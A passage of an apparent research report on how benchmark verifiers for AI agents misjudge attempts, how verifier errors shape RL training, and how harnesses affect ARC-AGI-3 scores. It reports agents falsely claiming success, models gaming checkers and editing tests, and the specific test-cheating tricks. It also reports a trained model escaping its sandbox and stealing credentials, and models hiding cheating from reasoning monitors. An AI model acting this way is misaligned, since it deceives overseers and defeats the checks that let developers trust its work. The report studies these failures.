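| WorkArena | Fields in business records | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | Words shared with a reference answer | 23 | 0 | 5 (21.7%) | 2 |

All five false fails on WebArena came from text matching. In one, the agent had to find which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five of those posts, but its answer was still marked as a failure.

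OSWorld's false fails occurred when its checkers did not recognise valid solutions. One of its tasks, about the battery percentage, was impossible because the virtual machine has no battery.

AssistantBench sends agents to the live web. One agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and then a CAPTCHA from Google. The reviewers found no false fails on this benchmark, perhaps because they included only attempts that scored zero, and AssistantBench's partial credit would usually have given some points to a correct answer in slightly different words.

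A field in a WorkArena business record often has only one correct value, so the checker is unlikely to reject a valid answer.

The samples for individual benchmarks are small. By the same method, the interval for false fails is about 10% to 42% for WebArena, 7% to 25% for OSWorld, and 0% to 14% for WorkArena. WorkArena's checks are probably more reliable than WebArena's, but the audit doesn't provide enough data to rank the others. In WebArena-Lite, Gan and colleagues found false fails in 8% to 11% of failed attempts, near the bottom of WebArena's interval.

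These percentages are shares of recorded failures, so they also depend on how good the agent is, and the same grader looks much worse in an audit of a strong agent. Suppose a grader rejects 14% of successful attempts and never accepts a failed one. If an agent really completes 45% of its tasks, about 10% of its recorded failures will actually be successes. If it completes 90%, about 56% will be, because it has few real failures.

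The results also depend on who reviews the attempts and whether they see screenshots. On the 104 attempts that all four reviewers labelled, which were harder than average, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% according to Claude Sonnet to 20.2% according to one of the human groups. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 false fails instead of 14, and Claude Sonnet found 6 instead of 10.

The audit could not detect false passes because it covered only attempts that had been graded as failures. Among the 122 attempts correctly graded as failures, the most common cause was repeating an action that visibly had no effect (36 cases). One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

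### Model judges compared with experts

Lù and colleagues did examine accepted attempts. Experts labelled 1,302 attempts by four models on five web benchmarks, and the researchers tested 12 model judges against these labels. They measured each judge's *precision*, the share of the attempts it accepted that really succeeded, and its *recall*, the share of real successes it accepted. The false-fail rate is 100% minus recall.

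The benchmarks' own rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%, so they rejected 44% of the successful attempts. The most precise of the 12 judges, based on GPT-4o, missed far fewer successes, with a recall of 83.1%, but its precision was only 69.8%, so about three in ten of the attempts it accepted had failed.

The 44% isn't directly comparable with the 10.7% that Dong and colleagues found, because the 44% is a share of successes and the 10.7% is a share of recorded failures. On WebArena, the published figures imply that the rules rejected about 46% of successes, and that these rejected successes made up about 24% of recorded failures. Dong and colleagues took their WebArena attempts from the same collection and found 21.7%, so the two studies agree fairly well.

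The next table shows the success rates on WebArena according to each type of grader.

| Agent's model | Experts | GPT-4o judge | WebArena's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge's scores were too high for every model and the rules' scores were too low. Both ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts scored it nine points lower. The judge overstated Qwen2.5-VL's success rate by 19 points and GPT-4o's by only eight, so subtracting the same amount from every score would not fix the ranking.

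Judges were much worse at detecting side effects, such as an agent buying things the user didn't ask for. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini flagged an attempt for side effects, the flag was correct only about 7% of the time.

### Why a judge shares the agent's blind spots

Some of the judges' mistakes came from accepting the agent's false claims. In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, the task was to open the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one. The judge, which could not see the screenshots, accepted the claim. Another agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the attempt.

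A judge that sees the screenshots can catch such mistakes, but only if the agent looked at the right page. If the only screenshot is the blank page from the kettle example, even a perfect judge can't tell any better than the agent whether the order went through.

*Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a desktop task in which the agent has to export a presentation as an image called "res.png". The judge can't confirm from the presentation program's window that the file exists and has the right content. In the paper's collection of 321 desktop attempts, the visible screen was typically enough to judge only 40. Judging 89 others required checking settings or other hidden state, and the remaining 192 required opening an output file. The researchers built the collection to test this problem, so other desktop work may have a different mix.

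### Verifiers that look for themselves

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, gave the judge access to the computer. After the agent finishes, their verifier, VAGEN, first tries to reach a verdict from the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If these are not enough, it looks at earlier screenshots. If it still can't decide, it runs commands, opens files or operates the programs itself. For example, it can check a purchase by opening the order page, which takes far fewer steps than finding and buying the product. The summary leaves out the agent's plans and analysis, so the verifier is less likely to adopt the agent's mistakes.

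Cui and colleagues tested VAGEN on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 361 OSWorld tasks. VAGEN agreed with human labels in 92.9% of cases. The best judge that only read the record of the attempt, using the same model as VAGEN, agreed in 84.7%.

VAGEN took an average of 17.4 steps to reach a verdict, compared with 28.5 steps for the agent's attempt. It viewed about 12 screenshots and wrote about 1,200 tokens. A judge that only read screenshots viewed 14 and wrote about 830 tokens, so the costs of running the model were similar. But VAGEN also needs the computer to stay in the state in which the agent left it, and its own checks can disturb that state, for example by closing a document with unsaved changes. Cui and colleagues recommend limiting what such verifiers may do.

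For the human labels, people first reviewed every attempt that OSWorld's scripts had accepted and found no false passes. A lenient checker can accept a poor result, as the zoom task shows, but apparently no agent in this test benefited from one. Two annotators then reviewed the failures. One found 37 false fails and the other found 35, with 34 in common. Those 34 are about 21% of the recorded failures, within the interval from the audit by Dong and colleagues. Counting them as successes raises the agent's score from 55.9% to about 65%.

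In one of the false fails, the agent changed Chrome's language to Korean with a command instead of the menus. In another, it named a photo "Mount Huashan.jpg", while the script accepted only a few other names, such as "Mount Hua.jpg". A third task was to add a column to a table that had columns A and B. The agent put the new column in D, and the script checked only C. Whether this was a false fail is debatable, since most people would probably expect the new column next to the others.

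By these labels, OSWorld's scripts were right about 91% of the time, so VAGEN was only slightly more accurate. Its mistakes were more evenly split between the two kinds, though. The published rates imply about 14 false passes and 11 false fails, compared with no false passes and 34 false fails for the scripts. VAGEN would therefore have scored the agent at about 66%, very close to the human figure.

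### The best verifiers of 2026

*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier in which a small trained model decides what to check and when to stop. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for web tasks that reads screenshots more systematically. *CUA-Universe* (2026) and *ANCHOR* (2026) report human checks of the model judges that selected their training data.

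| Verifier | Source of the correct labels | Attempts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CUA-Universe* | People | 960 | 97.0% |
| Cui and colleagues | People | 361 | 92.9% |
| Rosset and colleagues, first set | People | 140 | 81% |
| Rosset and colleagues, second set | People | 106 | 88% |
| *ANCHOR* | People | 100 | 87% |
| Shi and colleagues | Scripts | 321 | 86.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | Scripts | 614 | 74.1% (average of three benchmarks) |

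These figures can't be used to rank the verifiers, because the tasks and labels differ. When a script supplies the labels, a verifier loses points for disagreeing with it even if the script is wrong. For example, VAGEN's agreement is 92.9% with human labels but 83.1% with labels from OSWorld's scripts.

*CUA-Universe* reports the highest agreement between a judge and people. People considered 475 of 480 attempts that the judge accepted complete successes and the other five partial ones. They also considered 25 of 480 attempts that it rejected (5.2%) complete successes. The developers tested the judge only on their own benchmark's tasks, so it may do less well elsewhere.

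*VeriCUA* shows that a verifier's choice of what to check matters. One task was to put notes on every slide of a presentation. A verifier based on GPT-5.4 asked for a slide-by-slide comparison and never reached a verdict. The trained verifier looked for a single slide without notes, found one and stopped. Overall, it used about half as many tokens for its checks as GPT-5.4 did.

Training such a verifier is difficult because the researchers get only one try at checking each final state. The first check may change the state, and running the agent again may produce a different one. Wang and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that the strategy for checking matters more than the size of the model. On OSWorld, their small trained model agreed with the scripts in 82.0% of cases, while GPT-5.4 without this training agreed in 81.9%. Most of the small model's lead came from phone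 tasks, where it reached 77.5% and GPT-5.4 reached 64.0%.

Rosset and colleagues' judge, the Universal Verifier, works from the agent's record and can't inspect the environment. It proceeds in a more careful order than earlier judges, writing its criteria from the task before it sees the attempt so that the agent's behaviour can't influence them. It then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and checks the agent's claims against them. It scores the process separately from the outcome. An agent that finds the right product but can't buy it because the site requires a login gets full marks for the process and fails on the outcome.

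Rosset and colleagues compared it with the judges from WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web on 140 attempts by Fara-7B, a small web agent. They also ran the older judges with the newer GPT-5.2 model.

| Judge | Model | False-pass rate | False-fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% |
| WebVoyager's | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% |
| Online-Mind2Web's | o4-mini | 22% | 33% |
| Online-Mind2Web's | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% |
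| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% |

In these tests, a newer model made the older judges stricter, so they accepted fewer failures but rejected more successes. The Universal Verifier almost never accepted a failure, but it rejected about a third of the successes.

A score from this judge is therefore usually too low. On WebVoyager's tasks, the Universal Verifier gave Fara-7B a success rate of 37.9%, while WebVoyager's own judge gave it 74.6%. Correcting the lower figure for the error rates in the table gives about 55%. Those error rates come from Fara-7B's attempts, so the same correction doesn't work for GPT-5, whose score would rise from 71.0% to an impossible 104%.

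*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing the better of two attempts with a model judge. A judge that gives whole-number scores often produces ties, and on Terminal-Bench it gave both attempts the same score 27% of the time. The method instead averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Suppose the most likely score for both attempts is 4, with a probability of 60%. If the other 40% is on 5 for the first attempt and on 3 for the second, the averages are 4.4 and 3.6, so the first attempt wins. With this finer scoring, the judge preferred the successful attempt 77.5% of the time, up from 73.1%. The method uses more of the information in the model's output, but it doesn't give the judge new evidence about what happened in the attempts.

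People don't always agree about success either, which limits how closely any verifier can match human labels. Rosset and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the second set of attempts, kappa was 0.58 between their judge and people, and 0.53 to 0.57 among people. When the annotators saw the judge's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. The reasoning may have revealed mistakes they had missed, but it may also have swayed them.

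Rosset and colleagues also re-examined 30 attempts that Lù and colleagues' experts had labelled successful, and judged eight to be failures under their own guidelines. Some such disagreements are about what the user would accept. If a user asks for a restaurant booking through Resy and the agent makes it through OpenTable, the booking system can confirm that the table is booked, but not whether the user would accept a booking through OpenTable.

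## Environments built for training, 2025–2026

Developers increasingly train agents through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an agent attempts tasks in an environment and receives a reward when an automatic verifier passes the attempt. A verifier that wrongly passes an attempt during a test makes the agent's score slightly too high, but the same mistake during training also teaches the agent to repeat whatever it did in that attempt.

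### What an agent learns from one false pass

Many developers use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt earns a reward, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. As Li and colleagues set out, GRPO then gives each attempt an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

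Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change.

Suppose an agent tries eight times to fix a bug and fails every time, but weak tests accept one attempt that merely hides the error message. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or 0.33. The false pass gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) ÷ 0.33, or about +2.65, and the other seven attempts get about −0.38 each. Training therefore pushes the agent strongly towards hiding error messages. With correct verdicts, all eight rewards would have been 0 and the agent would have learned nothing from the task.

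The same mistake matters less when the agent often succeeds:

| Eight attempts | Verifier's mistake | Advantage of the misjudged attempt | Advantages of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fail | Passes one | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Four succeed, four fail | Passes one failure | +0.77 | +0.77 for successes, −1.29 for failures |
| One succeeds | Fails it | 0 | 0 |
| All succeed | Fails one | −2.65 | +0.38 |

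False passes do the most harm on tasks the agent almost never completes, which are often the tasks its developers most want it to learn. A false fail on such a task only wastes a rare success. Even if a verifier accepts only 1% of failed attempts at random, about 8% of groups of eight failed attempts will contain at least one false pass.

### Random mistakes and mistakes an agent can find

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what happens when a verifier's mistakes are random. In their model, learning depends on a number called Youden's index:

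J = 1 − false-fail rate − false-pass rate

A verifier that fails 10% of correct solutions and passes 5% of incorrect ones has a J of 0.85 (1 − 0.10 − 0.05). The difference it measures between two agents' test scores is therefore 85% of the true difference. An agent trained with an imperfect verifier still improves if J is positive, though more slowly than with a perfect one. It learns nothing if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. In experiments with a small model writing Python programs, training also went from helping to hurting as J fell below zero.

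Training runs are finite, though, so slower learning can still produce a worse agent. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that at a J of 0.3, the model reached 16.0% when most errors were false fails and 14.6% when most were false passes, compared with 20.8% with correct verdicts.

Training can tolerate considerable random error in the verifier's verdicts. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model on short Python problems and sometimes reversed all the verdicts in a group of attempts. With 20% of groups reversed, the final score was within one percentage point of normal training, though the uncertainty allows a loss of up to 2.9 points. Reversing a group's verdicts changes the sign of every advantage, so at a 20% rate the average advantage is still 60% of its correct value. Reversing the verdicts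 on individual attempts at the same rate harmed training more.

In these experiments, the software redrew the verifier's errors each time the model attempted a task, so no particular wrong answer reliably earned a reward. Real verifiers tend to repeat their mistakes. For example, a test suite that doesn't include 29 February will accept the same faulty date function every time.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built repeatable mistakes into a checker for decimal arithmetic. One version rejected correct answers in a certain format. The model stopped using that format and then learned almost as well as usual. Another version accepted any answer containing "Certainly". The model began its answers with that word and mostly kept doing the arithmetic properly, but once nearly every attempt passed, the advantages fell to zero and learning stalled.

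Accepting any answer that contained "python" reduced accuracy far more. The model wrote something that looked like Python code, which it couldn't run, and made up the output. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker and 64.3% with "Certainly". The false-pass rate at the start of training doesn't predict such a collapse, because it can be very low until the model starts giving such answers.

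Egashira and colleagues chose the mistakes deliberately, but models also find accidental ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained against a language-model judge. The judge tended to accept phrases that usually introduce reasoning, and eventually 94.26% of the trained model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

Some repeatable mistakes are less harmful. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined false passes in ordinary unit tests used as rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed accuracy on tasks kept out of training. A developer watching only the training reward would have thought the model was improving much more than it was.

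### One reward after hundreds of steps

A desktop task can take hundreds of steps, and the verifier often gives a single reward at the end. Basic GRPO applies the attempt's advantage to every step. If an agent opens three toaster pages before ordering the right kettle, training also reinforces opening the toaster pages. In a failed attempt, it discourages correct steps too. These errors should average out over many attempts, because useful steps are more common in successful ones, but each attempt needs its own virtual machine and may take a long time.

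The ENVS method of Zhou and colleagues searches for successful attempts before training starts. At each step, the agent proposes several actions, and the software groups similar ones. It then follows the most common alternatives on separate virtual machines and keeps only the branches that OSWorld's checkers accept. Training on these successes raised the share of tasks solved in at least one of eight attempts from 22.7% to 30.3%. An online method based on GRPO reached 26.7% and used about a third more computing time. Most of the tasks the ENVS-trained agent solved were ones it had trained on, and on the others the share rose only from 2.3% to 7.5%.

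Another remedy is to reward progress through checkpoints, like those in OSWorld 2.0. Eight failed attempts can then earn different rewards, and the agent can learn from the best of them. But dividing by the standard deviation of the attempts' rewards discards the size of the difference. If seven attempts meet 5 of 27 checkpoints and the eighth meets 6, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it alone had completed the task. One wrongly credited checkpoint can therefore affect training as much as a false pass on the whole task. Even correct partial credit can teach an agent to settle for partial success, as seems to have happened in WebShop.

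A judge can also score each step. This gives much more feedback, but it is often unclear whether a step will be useful, and the judge adds errors. The survey *Scaling Environments for LLM Agents in the Era of Learning from Interaction* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes cases in which trivial steps earned high rewards and models learned to repeat themselves. One remedy was to reward only the change in the judge's score from one step to the next, with a cap. The survey also reports that even leading judges scored some intermediate steps too highly.

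Step judges can also reward style. Gupta and Joshi report that rephrasing the answers of a model trained against a step judge removed 43% of its gain in reward. In another study, a small model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 71% to 31% after training with a step judge as the only source of reward.

### How Microsoft builds its Echoverse worlds

Live websites are even less suitable for training than for testing, because a training run may need thousands of attempts at the same task. *Echoverse*, published in July 2026 by Pandya, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft Research, describes twelve replacements they built. Ten imitate whole applications, such as email (EchoMail), banking (EchoBank) and holiday rentals (EchoStay). The other two give agents practice with many designs of a single kind of control, date pickers in one and nested search filters in the other.

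AI agents, supervised by people, do most of the building. They expand a few hand-written scenarios into a specification and a list of claims about what the application must do. Some agents write the application and its database, others test every claim, and others repair what fails. An application moves to the next stage once at least 95% of its claims hold and no serious fault remains.

The agents then write tasks about records in the database and query it for the correct results. An agent that can read the source code and the database checks that each task is possible through the interface. A task's inclusion therefore doesn't depend on whether a particular model can already solve it.

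The software grades a task that changes something by comparing the database before and after the attempt. A language model then checks the list of changes for the required one. It isn't given the agent's own account, so a false claim of success can't affect the grade. For questions, the model compares the agent's answer with the stored value and allows for rounding, so $288 matches $287.62. The state is stored in a database on the server, as in WebArena, rather than in the browser, as in REAL.

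The grader deliberately ignores extra changes so that an agent can pass if it stars an email and also marks it as read. But an agent that booked the right room and also cancelled another booking would pass too, so training on the grader's results would not discourage side effects.

Pandya and colleagues had GPT-5.4 attempt the tasks and kept 21,009 attempts that passed. They then trained a much smaller model, with 9 billion parameters, to imitate those attempts. Its average success rate across 14 sets of test tasks rose from 36.5% to 67.1%, compared with 80.7% for GPT-5.4. The gains were smaller on live websites, where its success rate rose from 66.5% to 71.5% on WebVoyager and from 40.5% to 43.4% on Online-Mind2Web.

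### Deep worlds, repaired worlds and a judge for every step

In Echoverse, a "deep" world supports every step of the work its tasks require, and early choices affect what is possible later. A "shallow" world may look convincing but offers only short, separate tasks. To compare them, Pandya and colleagues trained one model on each kind of world for two live sites, the recipe site Allrecipes and the AI platform Hugging Face.

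| Training | Allrecipes | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 80.0% | 48.0% |
| Shallow world | 75.0% | 48.0% |
| Deep world | 85.0% | 65.0% |

The researchers conclude that training in a shallow world can be worse than no training. But each site has only a few dozen tasks, so a drop of five points is one or two tasks. The improvement on Hugging Face is stronger evidence that depth helps, because it corresponds to about six of 37 tasks and the model also ran out of steps less often.

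Faults in an environment can look like faults in the agent. In EchoStay, agents could not reliably operate the control for the number of guests. It silently kept its default value, so bookings for other numbers of guests failed. Repairing the control raised the share of those bookings that could be completed from 48% to 78%. In EchoChat, the verifier no longer matched the data and could grade only 34% of tasks. After the researchers repaired it, it could grade 99%.

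After another round of repairs to EchoStay, a model trained there scored 38.5%, up from 16.2% for a model trained on the earlier version. The researchers tested each model on the version it was trained on, and the application, tasks and verifier had all changed between versions, so some of the gain may come from a fairer or easier test. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of better training.

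Imitating successful attempts is also limited because they contain few examples of noticing and recovering from mistakes. Pandya and colleagues therefore continued training with reinforcement learning in five of the worlds. They used only tasks that the model had solved one, two or three times out of four, since it learns little or nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail.

The database check gave every step in an attempt 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, and GPT-4.1 added 1 if the step had a visible effect and the next step built on it. A step therefore earned 2 if it was useful and the attempt succeeded, 1 if only one of these was true, and 0 if neither was. Training compared each step's reward with the average over all the steps in all eight attempts at the task. It did not divide by the standard deviation, so a one-point difference in reward stayed the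 same size across tasks.

The judge compared screenshots and had instructions to ignore the agent's description of its actions. If the attempt failed, its last step earned no step reward, and stopping with the wrong result carried a small penalty. These rules make it harder to earn reward for steps that don't advance the task, though an agent might still earn some by opening the wrong hotel's page and reading its reviews.

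After this training, the score on 125 separate tasks, measured by the database check alone, rose from 58.8% to 68.0%. The gain is about 12 tasks, and some of it could be chance. Pandya and colleagues do not report a run without the step judge, so it is unclear how much the judge contributed.

### Simulating an environment with a neural network

Echoverse's worlds are ordinary programs, even though AI agents wrote most of the code. Li and colleagues contrast such environments with ones in which a neural network predicts the agent's next observation. The prediction may be an image, text or a compressed internal representation.

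An environment written in code can restore a saved database in moments, run many copies at once and look up whether an order exists. Each new feature, however, takes a lot of work to build. A neural simulator can easily produce varied situations that nobody programmed, but it has no separate record of what is true in the simulated world.

When an agent buys a kettle on a simulated shopping site written in code, the site adds a row to its database, and the order history page reads that row. A neural simulator has no such record unless someone attaches a database. If it predicted an empty order history just after a purchase, a verifier could only check that prediction against the simulator's other predictions.

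Code doesn't guarantee realism either, as the broken guest control shows. A coded environment's database keeps one consistent record, but developers still have to check that the application handles that record as a real application would. With a neural simulator, they have to rely on the network for both consistency and realism.

In their survey, Huang and colleagues report that earlier projects often had a language model make up the results of an agent's tool calls, which avoided fees and technical failures. More recent projects use real services or stored databases to keep the results consistent with the real world. For three-dimensional worlds, where programming every detail is much harder, they cite Genie 3, a neural simulator that responds in real time and stays consistent for longer than earlier ones.

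It is unclear which approach trains better agents. Li and colleagues report that researchers have established ways to check an environment's correctness but have done much less to measure how realistic it is. They suggest combining the two approaches, so that a network could supply variety while code keeps the records.

### Reward hacking in coding environments

Some coding environments, such as SWE-Lancer, have let agents change the tests that grade them. Gupta and Joshi describe a small model that trained with this kind of access and eventually cheated in 99.9% of attempts, while solving only 1.2% of the problems. Isolating the tests prevents this, but wrong patches can still pass weak tests. In another study they review, a program that searched for such patches found one for 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. When a language model wrote extra tests to catch them, 61.9% of its tests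 rejected the correct fix.

The boat in CoastRunners learned a trick that was useful only in that game, but a language model that learns to cheat might learn something more general, such as that cheating is acceptable. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported evidence of this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Models that learned to cheat in coding environments that Anthropic used for training also misbehaved in unrelated tests, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*.

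Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce the result at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. As in the original study, they left three ways to cheat in the environment:

- The agent's answer can be an object that reports being equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds.
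- The program can exit with a signal of success before the tests check anything.
- The agent can add a file that changes the test report to "passed".

The researchers told the models about these tricks either by describing them in the prompt, with an instruction not to use them, or by first training the models on about 70,000 invented documents. All four models learned to cheat under most settings with the prompt, but only the two Olmo models did with the documents alone.

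The wider effects were much less consistent. One Olmo model's misalignment rate reached 65% in a test called Frame Colleague but was between 2.5% and 5.5% in three other tests. The documents may also have caused some of the change, because they made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning. The study is evidence that cheating can spread to other behaviour, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

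Golechha and colleagues also found that some models cheated but wrote their reasoning as if they were solving the problem honestly. This happened more often when training included a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. A monitor that relied on the written reasoning could miss the cheating.

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment at Anthropic for *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew agents could cheat. In simulated hacking tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials, and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. The starting model never made unauthorised attacks in these simulations.

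When there was no clear grader, the cheating model appeared aligned, and the researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. It seems to have learned to pursue a high score on the current task by almost any means, which is narrower than a general tendency to do harm. This makes the problem hard to detect, because ordinary tests of the model's behaviour showed little wrong. The environments were deliberately vulnerable, so the experiment shows what could happen without serious efforts to prevent cheating, not what normal training produces.

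OpenAI uses the term *reward-seeking* for a model that acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. It reports that, at some points in training, several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward. Such reasoning isn't always harmful, but it could help a model find a verifier's mistakes.

Developers can use a monitor to detect cheating, then either remove the suspicious attempts from training or penalise them. In *Steering RL Training*, a comparison of such methods, penalties reduced cheating more than removal did. But when the monitor was less accurate, penalties harmed the model's coding ability more, presumably because they punished some honest solutions. In some runs, the model also learned to exploit flaws in the monitor.

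## Games again, as tests of language-model agents, 2025–2026

By 2026, audits had found wrong verdicts in many of the best-known web, desktop and coding tests, and some agents had learned to cheat their graders. Games avoid part of this problem because a game can hide a lot from the player and still have a definite winner, as in the poker matches of the 2010s. A designer can therefore hide the map, the rules or even the goal without making the result harder to verify.

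The card game Slay the Spire can be made harder without changing what counts as a win. Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, which lists that researcher's reports, says leading models now win over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. A harder task on a website usually needs a new grading script, which may contain new mistakes.

### ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions

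The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit founded in 2024, runs the ARC-AGI series of tests, which began in 2019. The first two tests were sets of puzzles in which a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. The puzzles used for official scores were secret, but anyone could generate millions of similar ones for training. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report on the third test, gives a sign that models had been trained on many such puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code in its reasoning, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt had not mentioned it.

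ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games, of which 25 are public. On each turn, the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing changes until it acts. The agent learns from the prompt that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols that might reveal this.

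The agent therefore has to experiment. It might press a key, notice that one shape moved, and try steering that shape into others until a level ends. Later levels require the agent to combine what it learned in earlier ones. To make success by luck unlikely, the developers required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, except for the introductory levels. Random play solves one of those once in 355 attempts.

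The foundation paid ten members of the public to try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this selection, and doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

### How the score counts exploration

ARC-AGI-3 scores each completed level by comparing the agent's number of actions with a human's:

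level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median among the testers who completed the level. If it is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Every action counts, including those used to find out what the keys do, but the agent can reason for as long as it likes between actions. Taking fewer actions than the human figure earns a small, capped bonus.

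Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 for the first level to 5 for the fifth, and add up to 15. An agent that completes only the first three levels, at human speed, scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40%. At half that speed, it scores 10%.

The game records exactly whether a level is complete, but converting this into a score involves choices. An agent that finishes every level with three times as many actions as a human scores only 11%, so a low score can mean that an agent completes levels inefficiently, not that it fails to complete them. The foundation also stops an agent that uses five times the human number of actions on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible, since completing the level that slowly would score at most 4%. But stopping the agent also keeps it from reaching later levels, which could matter for an agent that starts slowly and then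 understands the game.

At launch in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

### 62.7% or 99.9% for the same model

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. This puzzled the company, because the model had finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.

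The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, enough for about 42 frames of 4,096 cells at one character per cell. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping messages, used *compaction*, in which the model summarises the conversation so far and continues from the summary. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

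François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, considered such settings fair if they were available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less even, but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs were clear.

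When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses on its semi-private games, which it shows to AI companies' models but does not publish. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features of the model's maker, in this case retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort.

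| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At maximum effort, the gap between the two columns is about 36 points. The games and scoring were the same in both, so the gap comes from what Astra could carry over from one move to the next. Extra reasoning helped mainly when the harness discarded it between moves, and made almost no difference when the harness kept it. Keeping the reasoning also reduced the cost of the maximum-effort run from $26,098 to $17,332.

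Memory matters this much because the agent cannot infer the rules from a single frame and has to learn them from its past actions and their effects. A score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore reflects both the model and its harness.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the same minimal interface for every company's model, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed with it. The shared interface makes the harness useful for comparing models. But the human testers could remember their thinking from the previous move, so the Provider Adapter is closer in this respect to the conditions behind the human baseline. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

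The form of the observation may also affect how well agents do. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines performance on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation's report had concluded that perception was not the limit, because a harness built at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0% to 97.1%. But that harness let the model run Python code on its past frames, which may have helped it perceive them, and on another game the model scored 0% with or without the harness. Astra's results show that a strong enough model can manage with a plain grid of numbers, but weaker models may still need help reading it.

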